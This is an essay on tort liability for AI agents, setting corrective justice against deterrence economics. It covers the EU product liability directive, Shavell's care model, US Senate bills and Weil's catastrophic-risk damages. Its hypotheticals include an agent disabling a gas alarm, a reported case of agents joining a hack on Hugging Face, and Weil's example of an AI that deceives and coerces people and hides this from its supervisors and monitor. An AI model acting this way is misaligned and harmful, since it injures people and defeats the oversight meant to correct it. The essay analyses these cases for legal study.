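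The decision helps the driver in one way, because an agent that operates a control panel is easier to describe as a product than a chatbot is. But one trial judge's reading of Florida law does not bind courts in other states, and the judge decided only that Garcia's allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app was defective.

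The European Union has legislated on this question. Soyer and Tettenborn concluded that AI by itself was "almost certainly not" a product under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, because it is not a tangible thing. Directive 2024/2853, which replaces the old directive for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, expressly covers software, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. It excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. People can claim for death, injury and damage to their private property, but not for purely financial losses, so the directive would help the driver but not the restaurant owner.

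Under the directive, a product is defective if it does not provide "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Most people would say that visitors are entitled to expect an agent to leave the gas alarm on. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and how any ability to keep learning after release affects its safety. The maker of Matthias's robot pet could therefore not escape liability simply because the pet had taught itself to gallop. The driver must prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them, but if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect or the link once the driver shows that it is likely. The developer's level of care does not matter at this stage.

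The developer can then raise what lawyers call the state-of-the-art defence. It escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge, at the time of release or while the product remained under its control, was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. The 1985 directive had a similar defence, and in 1997 the European Court of Justice explained that it depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not on what the industry normally knew or did. A developer could therefore lose because researchers had published a better test that most reasonable companies had not yet noticed. If it could still update the agent after release, a test invented a year later might count against it too.

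An English decision of 2001 suggests that the defence would not protect the developer in the careful case, even though every test then known had failed to show the behaviour. More than a hundred people had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions at a time when doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but could not tell which. The judge, Mr Justice Burton, held that the defence covers only risks that nobody knows about. Once people know that some products of a certain kind are dangerous, a producer that goes on supplying them does so at its own risk, even if it cannot identify the bad ones.

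On that reading, the careful developer would have to pay, because its industry knew that some agents disable safety devices and the developer only failed to find the tendency in this one. A court could instead read the directive more literally and ask whether any available method would have revealed the defect in this agent. Under that test, the developer would win. Burton's decision interpreted the old directive and does not bind courts in the EU, and a later English judge disagreed with part of his approach to what counts as a defect.

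Burton's reading also has some merit as a matter of justice. A company has had the fair warning that Gardner required if it knows what kind of harm its product may do, even if it cannot tell when, and sells the product under a law that makes it liable for that harm. The defence protects a company that had no such warning because nobody had imagined the danger.

A driver injured by the same agent, after the same tests, might recover the $2 million in one member state and nothing in another. The directive lets member states keep existing rules that deny the defence, and Finland and Luxembourg had abolished it altogether under the old law. States can also introduce new exceptions to it for particular kinds of product if the public interest justifies them.

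## The deterrence account and how its model works

On the deterrence account, courts are right to make a careful developer pay an injured driver $2 million if the prospect of such payments leads developers to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Economists can judge this from what accidents cost, what precautions cost and how far each precaution reduces the risk. They don't need to know whether anybody did wrong, so they can leave open the question, which philosophers dispute, of whether the payment can count as repair for a wrong.

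### The cheapest way to avoid an accident

Guido Calabresi, the judge in the *Zuchowicz* case, had helped found this approach decades earlier as a law professor at Yale. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), he argued that accident law, besides being just, should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. Preventing every accident would be a mistake, since a society that spent $10 million to avoid a $1 million loss would be worse off. Calabresi proposed putting the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply, because that party then has a reason to prevent the accident when prevention costs less than the accident would.

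At the warehouse, the driver could have avoided the gas only by carrying a detector or refusing the job. The distributor could perhaps have wired the alarm to a separate system. If that cost $5,000 per warehouse, the developer's 2,000 customers would have spent $10 million in total, while the developer might have protected them all by spending $2 million on testing and retraining. The developer would then be the cheapest avoider and should bear the cost of the accident, whether or not it was careless. In a 1972 article, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff pointed out that a court using this test only has to decide who was in the best position to work out which precautions were worth taking and to act on the answer. The court does not have to work that out itself.

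Economists found a similar calculation in negligence law. In January 1944, a tug's crew were adjusting the mooring lines of some barges in New York Harbor when one of them, the *Anna C*, broke loose. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo. The man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether its owner shared the blame for leaving it unattended. He reasoned that this depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the loss if it did (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). The owner was careless if B was less than P times L.

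Since precautions rarely remove a risk completely, economists compare the burden of an extra precaution with how much it reduces expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its size. If a $50,000 test cuts the chance of a $2 million injury from 6 percent to 2 percent, it prevents $80,000 of expected harm, so a developer who skips it is careless. In 1972 the law professor Richard Posner surveyed about 1,500 American appeal decisions from 1875 to 1905 and argued that judges had been following something like Hand's formula long before Hand wrote it down. Lord Reid ignored the cost of precautions in the cricket case, which does not fit this claim.

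### Choosing how much care to take

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, turned these ideas into the model that most economists now use. Let x be the amount that a possible injurer spends on care, p(x) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and L the loss if one happens. The best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x)L

The first term rises with care and the second falls, usually by less and less as the cheapest precautions are used up. The total is lowest where one more dollar of care reduces expected harm by one dollar, that is, where −p′(x)L = 1.

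This expression does not describe anyone's state of mind. It assumes only that the developer prefers paying less to paying more, and the warehouse agent matters only because it affects p(x), as a corroded pipe would. An economist can therefore agree that the system cannot do wrong and still have a reason to make the developer pay. Threatening the system itself would achieve nothing. As Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021) observe in *Liability for Robots*, robots have no wealth or freedom to lose, so the threat has to reach the people whose decisions make them more or less safe.

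Foresight still matters, but for a different reason than in the gap argument. A developer can only respond to liability if it has some idea of how its spending affects the risk. If nobody could have imagined a kind of harm, the prospect of paying for it would not have changed anyone's precautions against it. However, a company that expects unforeseen harms in general may spend more on looking for them.

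Suppose the developer is deciding how to test the agent before supplying it for ten years, and each injury costs $2 million. Without testing, the developer does not know whether this agent is one of the dangerous ones, so it expects five injuries, or $10 million of harm. Standard testing costs $2 million and leaves two expected injuries, or $4 million of harm. Exhaustive testing costs $6 million and leaves 1.5 expected injuries, or $3 million of harm.

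| Testing | Cost of testing | Expected harm left | Total cost | Developer pays under strict liability | Developer pays under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Standard | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million | $6 million | $2 million |
| Exhaustive | $6 million | $3 million | $9 million | $9 million | $6 million |

Standard testing has the lowest total cost. The first $2 million of testing prevents $6 million of harm, while the next $4 million prevents only $1 million, or half an injury on average. A reader who finds it callous to stop there is objecting to the value of $2 million per injury, which covers medical bills and lost earnings but not pain. If the court valued each injury at more than $8 million, exhaustive testing would be worth its cost.

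With no liability, the developer would pay only for its tests, so it would not run any. Under strict liability, it pays for both tests and injuries, and it chooses standard testing to keep the total down. Under negligence, a court that treats standard testing as reasonable care makes the developer pay for injuries only if it did less. The developer again chooses standard testing, which costs it $2 million rather than $10 million. It would make the same choice even if the court made a careless developer pay only for the injuries that the missing test would have prevented, because those come to $6 million, which is still more than the cost of testing.

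Both rules therefore lead to the same testing and the same injuries. They differ in who bears the remaining $4 million, which falls on the developer under strict liability and on two injured people under negligence. This difference determines whether the driver in the careful case is compensated, but it has no effect on how much care the developer takes.

Economists choose between the rules partly by asking who has the information. Under negligence, the court has to know how much testing is reasonable. If it wrongly demanded exhaustive testing, the developer would pay $6 million whether it complied or ran the standard tests and compensated the injured, so it might well waste money on the exhaustive tests. Under strict liability, the court only has to measure the harm, and the developer, which knows its own system best, works out how much testing is worthwhile. But every injury then leads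 to a claim, including those that careful developers could not have prevented at a reasonable cost.

### Whether to release at all

In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), Shavell added a second decision to the model, how much of a risky activity to engage in. A motorist can drive less as well as drive carefully, and a developer can decide not to release an agent even after testing it carefully.

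Suppose releasing the agent is worth $5 million to the developer before it pays for testing or injuries, and nobody else benefits. Even with the best testing, testing and injuries together cost $6 million, so society loses $1 million from the release. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that loss and would not release the agent. Under negligence, it would pay only the $2 million for standard testing, make a $3 million profit, and release the agent. This is the main economic argument for strict liability when careful conduct still leaves a lot of harm.

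The usual reply is that a release may benefit people whom the developer cannot charge. Rival companies may copy its methods, for example, and shoppers may pay less for food. If those benefits come to $3 million and the developer receives $5 million, the release is worth $8 million and costs $6 million. It should go ahead, since it would leave society $2 million better off. Under strict liability the developer would still lose $1 million and withhold the agent, whereas under negligence it would release it.

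The better rule depends on how large the outside benefits are compared with the harm that remains after careful testing. With $3 million of outside benefits, a release is worthwhile overall if it is worth more than $3 million to the developer. Negligence allows releases worth more than $2 million to the developer, so it wrongly allows those worth between $2 million and $3 million. Strict liability allows only releases worth more than $6 million, so it wrongly blocks those worth between $3 million and $6 million. With no outside benefits, strict liability allows exactly the worthwhile releases. If releases of different values are about equally common, negligence does better once the outside benefits exceed $2 million, which is half of the remaining harm.

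Supporters of strict liability can answer that a government that knew about the $3 million could pay it to the developer as a subsidy. The developer would then make $2 million by releasing the agent, even after paying everyone it injured. Ramakrishnan instead thinks a negligence court can consider the decision to release, so it could find the release careless when nobody else benefits and reasonable when others gain $3 million. Both solutions require somebody to measure benefits that are spread across strangers, and a jury in a trial about one driver's lungs seems badly placed to do that.

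### Leaving the rest to the manufacturer

Other people's care also affects the risk of accidents. If the developer had to pay for every accident, the distributor would have less reason to check that its gas alarm was on, and visitors might have less reason to obey warning signs. Guerra, Parisi and Pi propose a rule to deal with this, which they call manufacturer residual liability. A robot's operator pays if the operator was careless, and victims bear their own losses if they were careless. When both took due care, the manufacturer pays for whatever harm remains.

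In the careful case, the distributor followed the developer's instructions and the driver did nothing wrong, so the developer would pay the $2 million. If the distributor had failed to follow an instruction to inspect the alarm daily, it would pay instead. The court would not have to decide whether the agent's tendency to silence alarms was a flaw or part of its design, as it might have to under American product liability law.

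Their rule covers accidents that happen when a robot meets circumstances its makers did not foresee, which they call design limitations. They would leave malfunctions, such as a bug in the code, to ordinary product liability. One of their examples is a self-driving car that does not know that teenagers drag race on a certain street at weekends. They do not think a court could fairly call the car defective for lacking that information. But making the manufacturer pay for such accidents gives it a reason, which a rule based on defects might not, to build cars that learn about dangerous places and warn one another.

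They expect the rule to influence how much people use robots, as well as how safely. The manufacturer will raise its price by the expected cost of accidents, which for the warehouse agent was $200 a year per warehouse. A distributor that saved only $150 a year by using the agent at the old price will stop using it, and a rival manufacturer whose agent causes fewer injuries can charge less.

The rule depends on operators taking care. In the model they do, because a careless operator has to pay for the accident. The manufacturer can therefore expect to pay for nearly all the accidents that still happen. If many operators are careless anyway, the manufacturer will avoid paying for many accidents and have less reason to make its agent safer. The rule also gives developers no reason to consider benefits to other people. A developer that would gain $5 million from a release and bear $6 million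 in costs would not go ahead, however much they would have gained.

### Why the driver, and why $2 million

Guerra, Parisi and Pi assume that tort law aims to minimise the social cost of accidents. Theorists of corrective justice reply that lawsuits would look very different if that were so. In the worked example, the developer would choose standard testing just as readily if it had to pay the $4 million to the treasury and the two injured people received nothing. So far, the model justifies charging the developer but not paying the driver.

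Economists say damages should go to victims because victims know an injury has happened, and the chance of compensation gives them a reason to report it and prove who caused it. Hiring inspectors to find every accident, they say, would cost more. But this is a reason to reward whoever has the best evidence. An engineer who knew that the company had skipped the test might have better evidence than the driver, yet a court in a negligence case awards the damages to the driver. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Yeon-Koo Che argued in 1991 that it can be more efficient for the plaintiff to receive a different sum from the one the defendant pays. On their theory, the single sum that passes from injurer to victim is a convenience that a better system might abandon, whereas for Weinrib it is what makes the case one of private justice.

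The amount of damages raises a similar problem. Economists have a good explanation of why damages should roughly match losses, since a developer that expects to pay less than the full harm will take too little care. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) sets out Shavell's version of this point, in which an injurer that can lose at most y, where y is less than the harm, spends on care only until −p′(x)y = 1. In the warehouse example, a developer that expected to pay a quarter of the harm would face a total cost of $2.5 million without testing and $3 million with standard tests, so it would skip them. It would run the tests only if it expected to pay more than a third of the harm. This is why economists worry so much about injurers too poor to pay, and why some would increase damages when many victims never sue.

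For deterrence, damages need to be right only on average. Suppose one injured driver loses $3 million and another loses $1 million, and the developer could not have known beforehand who would be hurt or how badly. Awarding each driver $2 million would give the developer the same reason to be careful and save the court the expense of measuring each loss. Louis Kaplow and Shavell made this argument about accuracy in damages in 1996. A theorist of corrective justice would say that the court had left one driver $1 million short and given the other $1 million that nobody owed. In practice, courts hear evidence about each plaintiff's losses, at considerable expense.

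Suppose two developers skip the same test and release equally dangerous agents. One agent silences an alarm just before a leak, and its developer pays $2 million. The other silences an alarm where no pipe ever leaks, and its developer pays nothing. A court interested only in deterrence would have reason to charge the two developers equally, as Weinrib objected, because both created the same expected harm.

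Shavell's reply, in a 1984 article comparing liability with safety regulation, is based on information and expense. Officials would have to inspect every developer and estimate the risk each one creates, which the developers themselves usually know better. If a court waits for an accident, it knows where to look, and a developer that pays in full whenever harm occurs will pay the right amount on average. A one in ten chance of paying $2 million gives a developer as much reason to take care as a certain bill of $200,000, at least if it can afford both. The law does penalise carelessness that causes no harm when the police can spot it cheaply, as with speeding.

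This reply explains well when governments use fines, but it is weaker on what the driver is owed. AI agents often leave detailed records, so it may become cheap to find every agent that has silenced an alarm. An economist would then have reason to favor charging all careless developers in advance and barring the people they injure from suing. A theorist of corrective justice could welcome the charges and still hold that the injured driver had a claim, just as a speeding fine does not settle a pedestrian's claim against the motorist.

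Some economists reject the demand for a better fit. Kaplow and Shavell argued in *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002) that anyone who values fairness for its own sake will sometimes have to favour a rule that makes everybody worse off. Suppose 1,000 identical companies send drivers to one another's warehouses, and each is as likely to pay as to be paid. If making injurers pay cost $500,000 a year in legal fees and prevented no accidents, all the companies would be better off without it. But this shows only what people in that position should want from a legislature. The visiting driver is not in that position, because the driver has no agents that could injure the developer. Once the injury has happened, a cheaper rule that somebody might have adopted does not answer the driver's claim. Calabresi did not go as far as Kaplow and Shavell. He thought a scheme for reducing costs could be rejected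 as unjust, though he found it hard to say what justice required.

### Fewer injuries, but nobody to blame

The two theories differ most when a machine is safer than the people it replaces. Across the developer's 2,000 warehouses, night managers would injure about four people in ten years by wrongly silencing alarms, and the agent in the careful case would injure about two. Each of the managers' victims would have been wronged by somebody and could claim repair, but the agent's two victims would have no such claim if the developer was careful and nobody else was at fault.

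On the deterrence account, the choice is easy because two injuries are better than four. Philosophers who write about self-driving cars and autonomous weapons have found it harder. Some think the deepest difficulty is that society reduces injuries by giving up some people's chance of redress. A person hit by an autonomous vehicle does not seem merely unlucky, even though no careless driver hit them.

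Corrective justice, however, does not give anyone a reason to prefer the managers. A duty to repair wrongs is not a reason to have more wrongs to repair, just as a duty to keep promises is not a reason to make more of them. People are probably troubled that the two victims bear the whole burden of an improvement that benefits everyone else. Manufacturer residual liability would relieve much of that burden by paying them. But some victims want a wrongdoer to answer for the injury more than they want money, and the payment would not give them that.

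### The senators' proposals

American politicians had to consider these questions quickly in September 2026. Their main example was the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test their hacking skills, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

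Existing criminal law fits such an event badly. The main federal hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires prosecutors to show that a defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack anyone. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, would not bring a charge under the statute as it stands. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises on AI, thought that after several incidents no company could plausibly claim not to know what its agents might do.

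Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 29 September and chaired a hearing on rogue AI the next day. His partner on the bill was Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), the bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. A Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), describes a broader standard, under which developers would face civil and criminal liability if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that their agents could hack.

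The difference matters for deterrence because recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk, so a developer could reduce its liability by not finding out what its agents might do. Making it liable for what it should have known removes that incentive. A developer that took every reasonable precaution would not have to pay under either version.

The senators argued mainly that civil and criminal liability would give AI companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Hawley had used the same reasoning a year earlier, when he and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced a bill to treat AI systems as products. *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, from Hawley's office, listed safer design among the bill's aims. But at the September hearing he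 also said, "If you cause damage, you've got to make it right." This demand for repair goes further than his bill, since a company can cause damage without being reckless.

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, came closer to Hawley's slogan in his testimony. He told the senators that state tort law could already cover some of these cases. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he also proposed letting victims of attacks by AI agents sue under the hacking statute, and making developers and deployers strictly liable for serious injuries and deaths. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that on 7 October Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat in the House, proposed a bill to make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. The White House also favoured lawsuits over new rules, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s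 AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that experts doubt existing American law covers rogue agents at all.

Other Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee worried more about losing ground to China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said that if America paused, China would not. An economist could restate this as a claim that a national lead in AI has outside benefits for people who never pay the developer. If that is right, strict liability of the kind Ohm proposed might stop some releases that would leave the country better off. The objection is much weaker against Hawley's own bill, because a developer can avoid liability under it by taking reasonable care, which in the worked example costs $2 million on a release worth $5 million.

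## Harms too large or too widely spread for a lawsuit between two parties

Mass torts, in which one product or accident injures a great many people, are a severe test for corrective justice, which starts from one person's wrong to another. In the 1988 lecture *Mass Torts*, Fleming thought that law designed to do justice between individuals was inadequate for disasters such as thalidomide, asbestos and the Bhopal gas leak. Ripstein and Zipursky wrote a chapter on corrective justice and mass torts for Postema's *Philosophy and the Law of Torts* (2001), although they belong to rival camps, since Zipursky denies that tort law makes wrongdoers repair their wrongs. In the introduction, Postema observes that economists could explain some of the courts' boldest departures from traditional doctrine, including market-share liability, and counts Ripstein and Zipursky among the contributors looking for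 a better explanation.

A large number of victims does not by itself cause trouble for either theory. The trouble starts only when something else stops lawsuits from working. Suppose a careless update makes the warehouse agent silence alarms everywhere on the same night, and gas injures 500 drivers. The developer has wronged each driver and owes each one $2 million. A court might hear the claims together to save time, but it would be enforcing 500 separate debts. The prospect of a $1 billion bill would also have given the developer a strong reason to check the update.

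### Losses too small to sue over

Suppose an electricity company uses an AI agent to run its customers' freezers when electricity is cheapest. The developer skipped a standard test, and one hot weekend the agent leaves 300,000 freezers off for too long, spoiling $20 of food in each. The damage totals $6 million. Under corrective justice, the developer has clearly wronged each household and owes it $20, but none of them will collect because nobody hires a lawyer over $20. A developer that expects no claims has no financial reason to run even a $100,000 test that would have prevented the loss.

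The usual remedy is a class action, in which one victim sues on behalf of all. Rosenberg (1987), in *Class Actions for Mass Torts*, described this as "doing individual justice by collective means". The description fits when the money reaches the households. Often only a few victims file claims, and American courts sometimes give what is left to a charity. Deterrence is unaffected, because the developer pays $6 million either way, but a gift to a food bank does not repair what the developer did to a household that never heard of the case. Small losses therefore make individual lawsuits impractical without refuting either theory, though class actions fit deterrence more easily than corrective justice.

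### Victims whom nobody can match to a cause

The DES cases, in which each maker paid according to its share of the market, look less troubling for corrective justice if all the victims and all the makers are in court. Each woman then receives her full loss and each maker pays for roughly the harm its own pills did, so the only thing unknown is which maker harmed which woman. The California court's reason for helping the women also concerned the parties themselves. It held that between a negligent defendant and an innocent plaintiff, the defendant should bear the cost (*Accounting for Risk Disparity*, 2006).

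New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v Eli Lilly* (1989), letting plaintiffs collect even from makers that could prove they had not supplied DES to the plaintiff's mother (Page 2020, *Diethylstilbestrol and the Birth of Market-Share Liability*). Because such a company did not injure the plaintiff, its payment can serve as deterrence but not as repair. According to *The Challenge to the Individual Causation Requirement in Mass Products Torts*, Weinrib and other corrective justice theorists regard proof that the particular defendant harmed the particular plaintiff as essential to tort liability. Most courts have also been cautious, treating market-share liability as an answer to a dilemma peculiar to DES, according to *Beyond Market Share Liability* (2004).

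An AI system could create a harder problem, in which the victims know who made the system but not whether it hurt them. Suppose hospitals use a carelessly tested system to set doses of blood thinners for 100,000 patients. About 1,000 of them would have had a stroke anyway, and the system's doses cause another 300, but no doctor can tell which ones. Each of the 1,300 patients can show only a 23 percent chance that the system was responsible, so none can prove it more likely than not. If each stroke costs $1 million, the developer has done $300 million of harm and pays nothing. Both theories fail under the ordinary rule of proof, because the 300 people whom the developer wronged get no repair and liability gives the developer no reason to be more careful.

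Proportional liability would preserve deterrence but not corrective justice. If the developer paid every stroke patient 23 percent of the loss, or about $231,000 each, its total payment would equal the harm it caused. But most of the money would go to the 1,000 people it had not injured, while the 300 it had injured would receive less than a quarter of what it owed them. A court could also let all 100,000 patients sue for the risk before anyone fell ill, at $3,000 each for a 0.3 percent chance of a $1 million loss. Rosenberg, in *Individual Justice and Collectivizing Risk-Based Claims in Mass-Exposure Cases*, argues that deterrence is the strongest justification for claims based on risk alone, and perhaps the only one. That seems right, because nearly all of those patients would never have a stroke, so the developer would have no injury to repair.

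### Damages no company could pay

Purdue Pharma, which made the painkiller OxyContin, faced at least $40 trillion in potential liability when it went bankrupt. Under a plan that a bankruptcy court approved, some people who had become addicted might have received the minimum payment of $3,500, according to *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*. The Supreme Court later rejected the plan because of limits on bankruptcy courts' powers. On a corrective justice view, a judgment-proof defendant, meaning one that cannot pay the full damages, still has a duty to repair the harm. The theory can therefore still be used to work out what each victim ought to receive, even though the defendant lacks the money to pay it.

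The weakening of deterrence is a more fundamental problem, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer, worth less than $1 trillion, that can release a powerful model in two ways. The cautious release carries a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion in property damage, and the bolder one carries a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion but is considerably more profitable. Under strict liability, either disaster would take everything the developer owns, so liability gives it no reason to give up the extra profit.

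Suppose a developer worth $800 billion could earn an extra $2 billion from a bolder release, which would raise the expected harm to other people from $10 billion to $50 billion. The developer's own expected loss is 1 percent of $800 billion, or $8 billion, in both cases, so it chooses the bolder release for the extra $2 billion.

A negligence rule can change that choice because it gives the developer a chance of keeping its money. Suppose a jury would certainly find the bolder release careless but would have an even chance of excusing the cautious one. The cautious release then cuts the developer's expected loss from $8 billion to $4 billion, which outweighs the $2 billion in lost profit. Ramakrishnan adds that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following the best safety practices offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer has no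 such argument, and the decision may fall to people who care less about the risk.

A second example from Ramakrishnan helps show the limits of this advantage. A developer worth $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and it can choose among three safety programmes. He gives the costs and risks in the first two columns below, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Developer's expected cost if liable | Developer's cost if found careful |
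|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $4 billion | $100 million | Not applicable |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $2.01 billion | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $1.05 billion | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $400 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive programme. Under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one, because $60 million is the lowest cost it can expect to bear. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence liability gives it a significant incentive to adopt the better programmes. That is true of the advanced programme if the court accepts it as reasonable care, since the developer would then pay $50 million instead of $60 million. But if the court requires the comprehensive programme, complying costs $200 million,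 and a developer that cares only about money will stay with the basic programme and risk bankruptcy. The court would therefore get more safety by requiring only the advanced programme.

Real directors also care about their reputations and their jobs, which may make them more careful than this calculation suggests. But the prospect of bankruptcy can also make a company reckless. Ramakrishnan worries that a developer that has caused a ruinous accident may "gamble for resurrection" before the court gives judgment, taking new risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it has little left to lose. He thinks a negligence rule reduces this temptation but that any form of liability creates some.

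### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

Some disasters would leave nobody to sue, or no court to sue in. Corrective justice could still condemn the developer that risked one, but nobody could make or receive repair, and developers have no reason to fear compensation they will never have to pay. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes that courts add punitive damages in lawsuits over smaller accidents when the way a system did limited harm suggests it could easily have caused an uninsurable catastrophe.

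In his example, an AI system running a trial of a risky drug cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part. It hides this from its human supervisors and from the AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, who lose $100,000 each. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected harm from that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

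In *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, an interview with Filan, Weil says such awards should rise with the uninsurable risk the developer created by deploying the system as it did. They should also rise with how much precautions against the actual injury would have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Stopping a system from deceiving its supervisors would reduce the risk of both injury and catastrophe, whereas correcting a faulty dosage table might prevent only the injury. Juries' estimates would be rough, but Weil thinks they need only avoid being consistently too high or too low, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay.

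The example ignores the chance that no smaller accident comes before the large one. If a smaller accident had a one in ten chance of coming first, the developer would expect, before deploying the system, to pay only $200 million for creating $2 billion of expected harm. The award would have to be $20 billion to make up the difference, and Weil told Filan that insurance policies tend to cover no more than about $10 billion. He concedes that his proposal works badly if small accidents rarely precede large ones. That is a serious concession, because a system that hid its misbehaviour better than the one in his example would produce no lawsuit until it did something much worse.

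American courts would also resist such awards. They normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, a requirement Weil wants to drop. The Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation, and these would be 200 times the compensation. In *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), it ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people outside the lawsuit.

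A theorist of corrective justice would object to Weil's award for a similar reason. The extra $20 million that each participant collects reflects a catastrophe that might have harmed millions of strangers but never happened, and those strangers receive nothing. The participants may well deserve more than $100,000 because the system deceived and coerced them, but the additional amount should depend on how the system treated them, not on what it might have done to others. Weil defends the awards on the ground that, like punitive damages, they deter people whom compensation alone would not. That is a reason to charge the developer $2 billion, but it does not explain why the money should go to the 100 participants.

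A legislature could answer this objection without losing the deterrent by sending most of the $2 billion to the treasury and leaving the participants enough to make suing worthwhile. Nobody would then have to describe the extra money as repair. Some American states already take a share of punitive awards.

### Insurance and its ceiling

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance in amounts that rise with the dangerous capabilities of their models. A developer could deploy its system only if it found affordable coverage or raised the money from investors instead. Victims would be more likely to get paid, which serves corrective justice. Developers would pay for risk from the day of release, and an insurer might judge that risk less optimistically than a company that believes in its product.

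But the amount an insurer can pay is also limited. Filan calculates that $10 billion would cover about 1,000 deaths, at the $10 million per life that American regulators use. An insurer that can lose at most $10 billion has no reason to charge more for a 1 percent risk of $5 trillion in damage than for a 1 percent risk of $1 trillion. Compulsory insurance is therefore most useful for small developers that could not pay for an ordinary accident.

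In the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, Congress limited nuclear operators' liability and required them to insure up to the limit, leaving the public to bear most of any larger loss. When van der Merwe and colleagues suggested the Act as a possible model for AI, Weil objected that engineers know how to make reactors safe, but nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He wants developers or their insurers to bear the extreme risk because they are the ones who can reduce it.

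### Justice between the parties at this scale

Ramakrishnan believes that justice between plaintiff and defendant is central to tort law, but he mostly sets it aside when he writes about AI, mainly because the stakes can be so large. When an activity risks something like a biological catastrophe, he finds it plausible that preventing harm and providing benefits "swamp" the importance of that justice. He adds that even someone who cared only about rights could object to a liability rule that hurt third parties, for instance by keeping useful defensive tools off the market.

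A defender of corrective justice can accept most of this, because corrective justice is not a theory of how much risk a society should run. Ripstein himself notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that most scholars accept a legal system's authority to replace negligence claims with other arrangements, as New Zealand did with public insurance for personal injuries. If a state may do that for car crashes, it may also restrict the release of models that could help someone make a virus.

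*Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources* argues that common-law courts treat death and bodily injury as irreparable, because money is a poor substitute for either, and that deterrence is therefore vital even in a system of individual rights.

A rule against dangerous releases takes nothing from the driver, so the two considerations usually don't compete, though Ramakrishnan's word "swamp" suggests a contest that the larger one wins. They conflict when a court rejects a valid claim to protect the benefits that AI brings to other people. The driver would then bear a loss for everyone else's sake, and an accident in one warehouse poses no catastrophe that would justify that.

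### Funds and rules made in advance

A compensation fund would suit the stroke patients because it could pay all 1,300 without deciding whom the system had injured. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes that AI companies pay into guarantee schemes like those that protect bank deposits. The schemes would compensate people whose lawsuits would probably fail because nobody could have foreseen the harm, or because proving the case would be too complicated or expensive. Similar funds paid victims of the 11 September attacks and of the Deepwater Horizon oil spill.

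Under their proposal, claimants would give up the right to sue only if they accepted the fund's payment. That choice matters for corrective justice because a fund that replaced lawsuits altogether would release careless developers from what they owed. The driver in the careful case would probably take the payment, while the driver in the careless case could refuse it and make the developer answer in public for the missing test.

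A fund weakens deterrence if every company contributes the same amount, since careless companies then spend less on safety and share the cost of their accidents with the rest. Erdélyi and Erdélyi therefore prefer contributions that vary with risk, which requires estimating each company's risk. They also assumed in 2020 that an AI disaster large enough to exhaust a fund was very unlikely. The recent California and New York statutes suggest that legislators now take catastrophes more seriously, and a fund built for ordinary accidents could not pay for a $1 trillion disaster.

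Advance regulation works without a victim, a warning accident or a solvent defendant, so it naturally complements tort where both theories fail. Ramakrishnan concludes that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and must empower officials or independent experts to check their work before anyone gets hurt. He would consider heavier penalties for developers that fail to investigate, but doubts that any change to liability would be enough.

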